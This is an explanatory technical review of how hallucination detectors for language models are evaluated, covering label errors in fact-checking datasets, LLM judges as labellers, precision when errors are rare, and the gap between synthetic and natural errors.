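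Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated hallucination detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. Valjakka and colleagues cite it as evidence that automatic metrics can overstate progress, or rank methods wrongly, when they match human judgments of fact poorly. A new detector's reported gain may therefore shrink when it is tested against better labels, especially if the original labels came from a similarity rule.

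### Errors in existing datasets

Using a published dataset doesn't avoid the problem, because its labels can be wrong too. Seo and colleagues, who built the ClearCheck detector, audited 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each claim came with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Reading every document would have taken too long, so they narrowed the search:

1. Four language models judged each claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the stored label.
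2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations for completeness, logic and sound reasoning. Only cases that all three approved went further, which left 344 claims.
3. Two annotators, from a group of five of the paper's authors, examined each case. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the claim was debatable. Each case took about four minutes.

They judged 159 claims (9.1% of the full set) to be ambiguous. Another 117 had the wrong label, which is 6.7%, though the paper's introduction gives 6.6%. The model was clearly wrong in only 68 cases, about one in five of those where it contradicted a stored label and its reasoning satisfied all three judges.

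The annotators agreed on 52.4% of cases in the first round. They then reviewed 171 disagreements to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. Agreement was low partly because the selection process rarely let easy claims through to this stage.

The label for many ambiguous claims depends on how much a reader may infer. One claim is supported only if the reader knows that "United" and "Red Devils" both refer to the football club Manchester United. In other cases the wording has two reasonable meanings, or the document gives 1,000.3 and the claim gives 1,000. A second opinion won't necessarily produce a correct label for such claims, because the task doesn't specify which label is correct.

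In one set of news summaries, claims were often originally labeled unsupported even though the document supported them. Cleaning the labels raised the number of supported claims from 47 to 62 and cut the number of unsupported ones from 47 to 21, with 12 set aside as ambiguous.

After correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims, Seo and colleagues compared nine models again. These are the top five, with macro-F1 scores and ranks:

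| Model | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small specialised detector, went from slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1 to four points behind it, so anyone choosing a detector from the original scores might have picked the wrong one.

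The new ranking may also be biased. The researchers examined a label only if at least one of four general language models had given a different label, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's answer. A wrong label stayed if all four models had given the same one. This procedure would tend to favour general models over MiniCheck. The researchers left the four models out of the ranking, but OpenAI made two of them as well as o1, and similar models may make similar mistakes.

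The same selection probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous claims under the original labels, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck had the best score at 30.9. A claim could enter this group only if a general model had already contradicted its label, so other general models were likely to contradict it too. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

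They also warn against applying the combined figure of about 16% to the original datasets, because they filtered the claims before the audit and never inspected the 1,405 claims that their procedure passed over.

### When an LLM judge may be enough

Fujikawa and Sato provide the best evidence for trusting automatic labels. They used GPT-5 mini to label the short answers on which they trained and tested their probes. When GPT-5 mini labelled an answer wrong, they had it check again using its own knowledge, and dropped the answer if it then judged the answer factual. To test this procedure, they ran it on 2,000 TruthfulQA answers that already had human labels.

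That left 1,853 answers, and GPT-5 mini matched the human label on 95.3% of them (kappa 0.91). It missed four of the 873 wrong answers and marked 83 of the 980 correct ones as wrong, typically because those answers were hedged or incomplete.

In the Helsinki study, GPT-5-mini did much worse on answers to TruthfulQA questions, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.66 even with the factual-correctness prompt. Length is a likely reason, since nearly two thirds of those answers reached the token limit. Fujikawa and Sato tested their judge on answers that came with labels, not on answers from their own models, which no one labelled by hand. The 95.3% therefore shows how well the judge did on one kind of answer, but not how accurate the labels in their experiments were.

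Discarding answers also raised agreement. If all 147 discarded answers were ones that GPT-5 mini had at first wrongly flagged, its agreement without the second check would have been 88.3%. In the main experiments, the procedure discarded about 3% of answers to TriviaQA questions but 18% to 25% of answers to SQuAD questions. Detectors may score higher on the remaining answers than they would on the full set, because doubtful cases are probably harder.

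In a second, more convincing test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabelled 3,600 of the test answers and agreed with GPT-5 mini on 94.1% of them (kappa 0.86). With the new labels, the average AUROC of the researchers' best probe fell from 89.7% to 87.9%. Sonnet then used web search to recheck answers that didn't contain the reference answer word for word and those on which the two judges disagreed. With these labels, the probe's AUROC was 88.3%. The probe ranked first with all three sets of labels.

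This suggests that judge labels can be good enough to rank detectors on short answers when the differences are large. They can't show which detector is better when the scores are close. With Sonnet's labels before the web search, for example, the best probe scored only 0.2 points above the runner-up.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Sonnet was more lenient than the other judge towards partly correct lists, and every detector lost 4 to 6 points. Neither judge was necessarily wrong, since the right label depends on whether a partly correct list should pass.

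Agreement between two judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because language models can share misconceptions or gaps in knowledge. Rechecking with web search reduces this risk, but only for the answers the procedure selects.

### What a sound labelling protocol contains

Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating which standard the labels follow, writing that standard into the judge's prompt, and checking the judge on a small set of human labels. The other findings suggest some additions. A researcher who wants to measure factual correctness could proceed as follows:

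1. **Define an error with examples.** The instructions should cover true additions, false additions, hedged answers and partly correct lists. People and LLM judges should get the same rules.
2. **Have two people label a random sample independently.** The sample should come from the answers that the detector will face, including long ones. The annotators should look up specific details and record their sources.
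3. **Settle disagreements.** A third person can decide cases where one annotator made a slip. Ambiguous answers should have their own label, with results reported both with and without them.
4. **Test the judge on the sample.** False alarms and misses need separate figures, broken down by answer length and by the model that wrote the answer. A single kappa would hide the difference between GPT-5.4's errors and Llama-3-8B's.
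5. **Check some answers on which the judge and the label agree.** An audit that examines only disagreements can't find errors that they share.
6. **Score the detectors again with a second set of labels.** If their order changes, the test can't support a claim about which is better. The researcher should also report how many answers the procedure discarded.

The sample that people label doesn't have to be huge, but 100 answers may be too few. If a judge's true agreement with people is 90%, a random sample of 100 answers gives a margin of error of about 6 points, and a sample of 300 gives about 3. Measuring agreement separately for long answers or for each model takes a larger sample, because each group contains only part of it.

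## Do test scores hold for errors that occur naturally?

Even with perfect labels, a detector's test score may not apply to ordinary use, because tests usually contain far more errors. Half of the answers in HaluEval's question-answering test are wrong, and FactCHD's synthetic answers are also evenly split between right and wrong. The rate was much lower for the real text in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), where two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews of AI research papers with the papers themselves. Only 20 reviews (1.7%) contained a hallucination, defined as a claim that the paper contradicts or doesn't support.

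### What rarity does to precision

Let π be the share of items that contain an error, r the detector's recall, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags. Then:

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of sound items. On a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of its flags would be right. On the 1,161 reviews, it would catch 18 of the 20 errors but also flag 114 sound reviews, so only 18 of its 132 flags (14%) would be right. For half of its flags to be right while it still caught 90% of errors, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.6%.

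A clean verdict would still be informative. The detector would pass 1,029 reviews, and only two of them would contain an error.

A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more errors. The size of the trade-off depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of sound and faulty reviews form two bell curves of equal width, the same detector would give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Errors caught, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged | Precision |
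|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18.0 | 114.1 | 14% |
| 5% | 82% | 16.4 | 57.1 | 22% |
| 1% | 59% | 11.9 | 11.4 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 63% |

The AUROC is 96% in every row. Even at that level, users of a detector may therefore have to choose between many false alarms and many missed errors.

### From inserted errors to real ones

HalluPeer was designed to train and test detectors on inserted errors. It covers 12,000 papers and 38,063 reviews from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Lin and colleagues made the errors as follows:

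1. Three language models divided nine broad types of error, such as wrong numbers and exaggeration, into narrower ones. After experts had removed overlaps, 205 specific types remained, each with an instruction for producing it.
2. A model selected reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the summary judgment on the paper. This was meant to exclude reviews that already contained errors.
3. The model checked which types of error would fit each sentence.
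4. Qwen3-32B rewrote the sentence to add the error.
5. A final check discarded rewrites that had the same meaning as the original.

The last step shows that the meaning changed, but not that the new sentence is false, so some sentences labelled as errors may be true.

Lin and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-32B on altered ICLR reviews. It had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85% on altered and unaltered NeurIPS reviews. They then ran detectors on the 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, which the experts had labelled without seeing any detector's output.

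| Detector | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HalluPeer | 16 | 264 | 6% |

After training on inserted errors, both Qwen models caught more real errors and raised fewer false alarms. But the larger model's precision was 7% on the real reviews, compared with 87% on the synthetic test.

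Most of that drop comes from flawed reviews being rarer among the real reviews. The synthetic results imply that the trained Qwen3-32B flagged about 13% of unaltered reviews. At that rate and with the same recall, its precision on the real reviews would have been about 10%. It flagged 22% of the sound real reviews, which lowered precision a little further. Some of these false alarms occurred because reviewers had repeated the paper's own exaggerated claims.

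A second check gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues ran their trained detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 of its flags by hand. Only 11 of them marked genuine errors. In one, a reviewer asked why the authors had set a threshold at 0.5, when the paper uses 0.2. In another, the reviewer named the wrong version of a language model.

The synthetic results would also have been a poor guide to choosing a detector. On whole reviews, the trained Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.90. The best prompted model, GPT-5.2, had 0.68, barely above the 0.67 for flagging everything. Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't part of that comparison, but on the real reviews its flags were far more reliable than those of any trained model.

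Lin and colleagues suggest using their trained model as a first screen, since it cut 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the 20 errors. Claude's output would require only 20 checks but leave three errors undetected. The trained model's 252 extra checks are worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 84 times as bad as doing a check. With only 20 errors, even the difference in recall is uncertain, because a detector that caught all 20 could have a true recall as low as 83%.

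Other tests made the trained detector look more robust than this. When Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead of Qwen, the detector's F1 changed by at most about two points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector doesn't rely on quirks of style. But in these tests a model wrote every altered sentence and a person wrote the rest of the review, so the detector could have learned to notice the difference. That difference can't easily explain how it found all 20 real errors, but it could have inflated the synthetic scores.

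The 1.7% figure for peer reviews can't be used to estimate how often chatbots answer users' questions wrongly, because people wrote the reviews, the reviews mix facts with opinions, and they are judged on faithfulness to a long paper. But with chatbot answers too, a detector's precision falls when errors are rarer, and its false alarms need to be measured again on real text.

### Inserted and natural errors in model answers

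In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) divide test data into three kinds. Natural data contains errors that models made while doing the intended task. Semi-natural data also contains errors that models made, but under conditions researchers chose to provoke them, such as withholding a document the model needs. Synthetic data contains errors that researchers created.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that detectors checking answers to questions can score much lower on natural errors than on errors written on request. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on each of several datasets and tested it on other items from the same dataset. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. On two datasets of natural errors, its F1 was 0.671 (RAGTruth) and 0.663 (the team's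 own TRIVIA+).

In TRIVIA+, 35% of the answers are wrong, so the rarity of errors explains almost none of this drop. The rates below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | HaluEval: wrong answers caught | HaluEval: right answers flagged | TRIVIA+: wrong answers caught | TRIVIA+: right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 99% | 0.1% | 77% | 30% |
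| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 87% | 24% | 82% | 29% |

The prompted judge did about as well on natural errors as on synthetic ones. The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on synthetic errors but slightly worse than the judge on natural ones, probably because it had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. HaluEval also has about six times as many examples as TRIVIA+, so the amount of training data may explain some of the difference. Belikova and Rykov say more generally that extra training often makes a detector more accurate on similar data but less able to handle other data.

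Natural errors can be common. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 question–answer pairs from real conversations with 25 models in 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the pairs, including answers that ignored the question. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates and times.

The best detector given one pair at a time, Qwen3-32B, had a precision of 63% and a recall of 65%, which implies that it flagged about 17% of sound answers. If its recall and the share of sound answers it flagged stayed the same, its precision would be 85% on a topic where 60% of answers are wrong and 17% on a topic where only 5% are. Current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, so the lower precision is probably closer to what a user would now see on everyday questions.

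The detector's F1 of 0.64 looks less poor given that the average F1 was 0.74 when Ren and colleagues scored pairs of annotators against each other in the same way.

### HalluScoring 2026

The competition *Halluscoring 2026* tested how well Arabic detectors work on new questions and new answering models. It used data from HalluTruthQA-4K and some of the answers in HalluScore. HalluScore has 14,059 answers, from 17 models that each answered 827 questions. People labelled all of these answers, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 for every model.

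HalluScore is semi-natural because its developers kept questions that consistently led models to hallucinate. One question was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945. Qabbani did graduate that year, but from the University of Damascus.

Thirteen teams took part across the competition. Their detectors could have at most 13 billion parameters and couldn't search for evidence, and the organisers ran them on hidden test answers. For the detection task, teams trained on 4,705 answers from five models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3. One test had 1,030 answers by five known models to new questions. The other had 412 answers by two new models, also to new questions. These are the AUROC figures for selected systems:

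| System | Development set, known models | Test, known models | Test, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGLAT | 94.1 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| ARBERT (organisers' baseline) | 92.1 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| AyahVerse | 92.2 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| NAMAA | 92.6 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Anhnamxtanh | 79.4 | 66.0 | 62.3 |

REGLAT won the first test by averaging three small Arabic text classifiers, and NAMAA won the second with one. Systems that used larger generative models did worse. REGLAT's lead over the baseline on known models was 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on a test of this size.

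Most systems lost a few points because of the new models, but the leading ones lost about 16 between the development set and the test set. New questions can't explain the larger drop, because the detectors hadn't seen the development questions either. The drop comes from a change in the data. The published counts imply that 800 of the 1,300 development answers came from HalluTruthQA-4K, while all the test answers came from HalluScore. Mixing sources can also inflate AUROC, because if one source has more errors, a detector can score higher just by recognising the source.

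In a second task, systems labelled an answer and then picked the correct answer from six candidates. Half the score was the F1 for labelling, averaged over the two classes, and half was the share of items on which both decisions were right. Anhnamxtanh, one of the weaker teams on detection, won with 85.7% on general knowledge. Its model predicts which candidate is true and which one the answer matches, and flags the answer if the two differ.

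That score comes from a setting in which systems saw the candidates before labelling the answer. Without them, Anhnamxtanh still scored 83.5%, but the other three teams lost 10 to 15 points. A chatbot user has no list that is certain to include the right answer, so the lower scores are more relevant. Even these scores come from a test in which one model wrote all the training and test answers.

### New subjects, languages and models

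Other studies also suggest that changing the data can affect a detector's performance more than changing the answering model. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems. It performed well on mathematics answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but its results on code showed that it needed broader training. *AURORA* (2026) reports 96.8% accuracy for its detector on familiar data and 80.1% in a test of generalisation. When they introduce OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues also cite work in which the effectiveness of detectors varied substantially with how they were tested.

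There is less evidence about whether scores hold across languages. According to *CrossHallu* (2026), detectors that read a model's internal states have been studied mainly in English. Multilingual models may represent different languages in similar ways in their deeper layers, which would let a detector trained in one language work in another, but an English score alone can't show whether it does.

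It is less clear whether detectors built on older models' errors can catch those of current models, because the detectors that transferred well did so mostly between models of similar age. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test on image captions, found that stronger models make fewer errors and that those errors are harder to detect. Gemini 3 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.5% for ShareGPT, an older source of captions.

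Gemini 3's lower error rate would reduce precision even if its errors were equally easy to find. A detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct sentences would have a precision of 74% on the ShareGPT captions and 36% on Gemini 3's. Precision would fall further if the errors were harder to find. Captions differ from answers to questions, but the same pattern seems likely in answers, because the mistakes a strong model still makes are often plausible.

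Confident errors are a particular risk. In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" each time, but the correct answer is football. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers would miss this error, and a good average score could hide how often such errors happen. If more of a newer model's errors are of this kind, a detector tuned on an older model's more varied errors could lose much of its recall.

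### What to measure before relying on a detector

Anyone who plans to use a detector should test it on answers from their own model to their own users' questions. The main things to measure are how common errors are, how many flags are right at the chosen threshold, and how many errors the detector misses.

A simple random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. At the rate in the peer reviews, 300 items would contain about five errors, too few to estimate recall. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged answers separately. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers a month and its detector flags 1,000 of them:

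| Group | Answers | Hand-labelled sample | Wrong in sample | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 400 | 4 | 90 |

The estimated precision is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The service gives about 390 wrong answers a month (3.9%), and the detector catches 300 of them (77% recall). Recall is much less certain than precision, because finding four errors in 400 unflagged answers is consistent with about 25 to 230 missed errors, which puts recall between 57% and 92%. Narrowing that range would require labelling many more unflagged answers.

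The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If the detector gives a reliable probability p that an answer is wrong, flagging the answer is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag any answer whose probability of being wrong is above 1/21, or about 5%. Most detectors' scores aren't reliable probabilities, so the service first has to find out how often answers with a given score are wrong.

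Anyone using a detector should choose its threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure precision and recall on another, because the threshold that scores best on a small sample does so partly by luck. Topics with very different error rates need separate precision and recall figures. A new answering model requires a new labelled sample, since the number and kind of errors may have changed.
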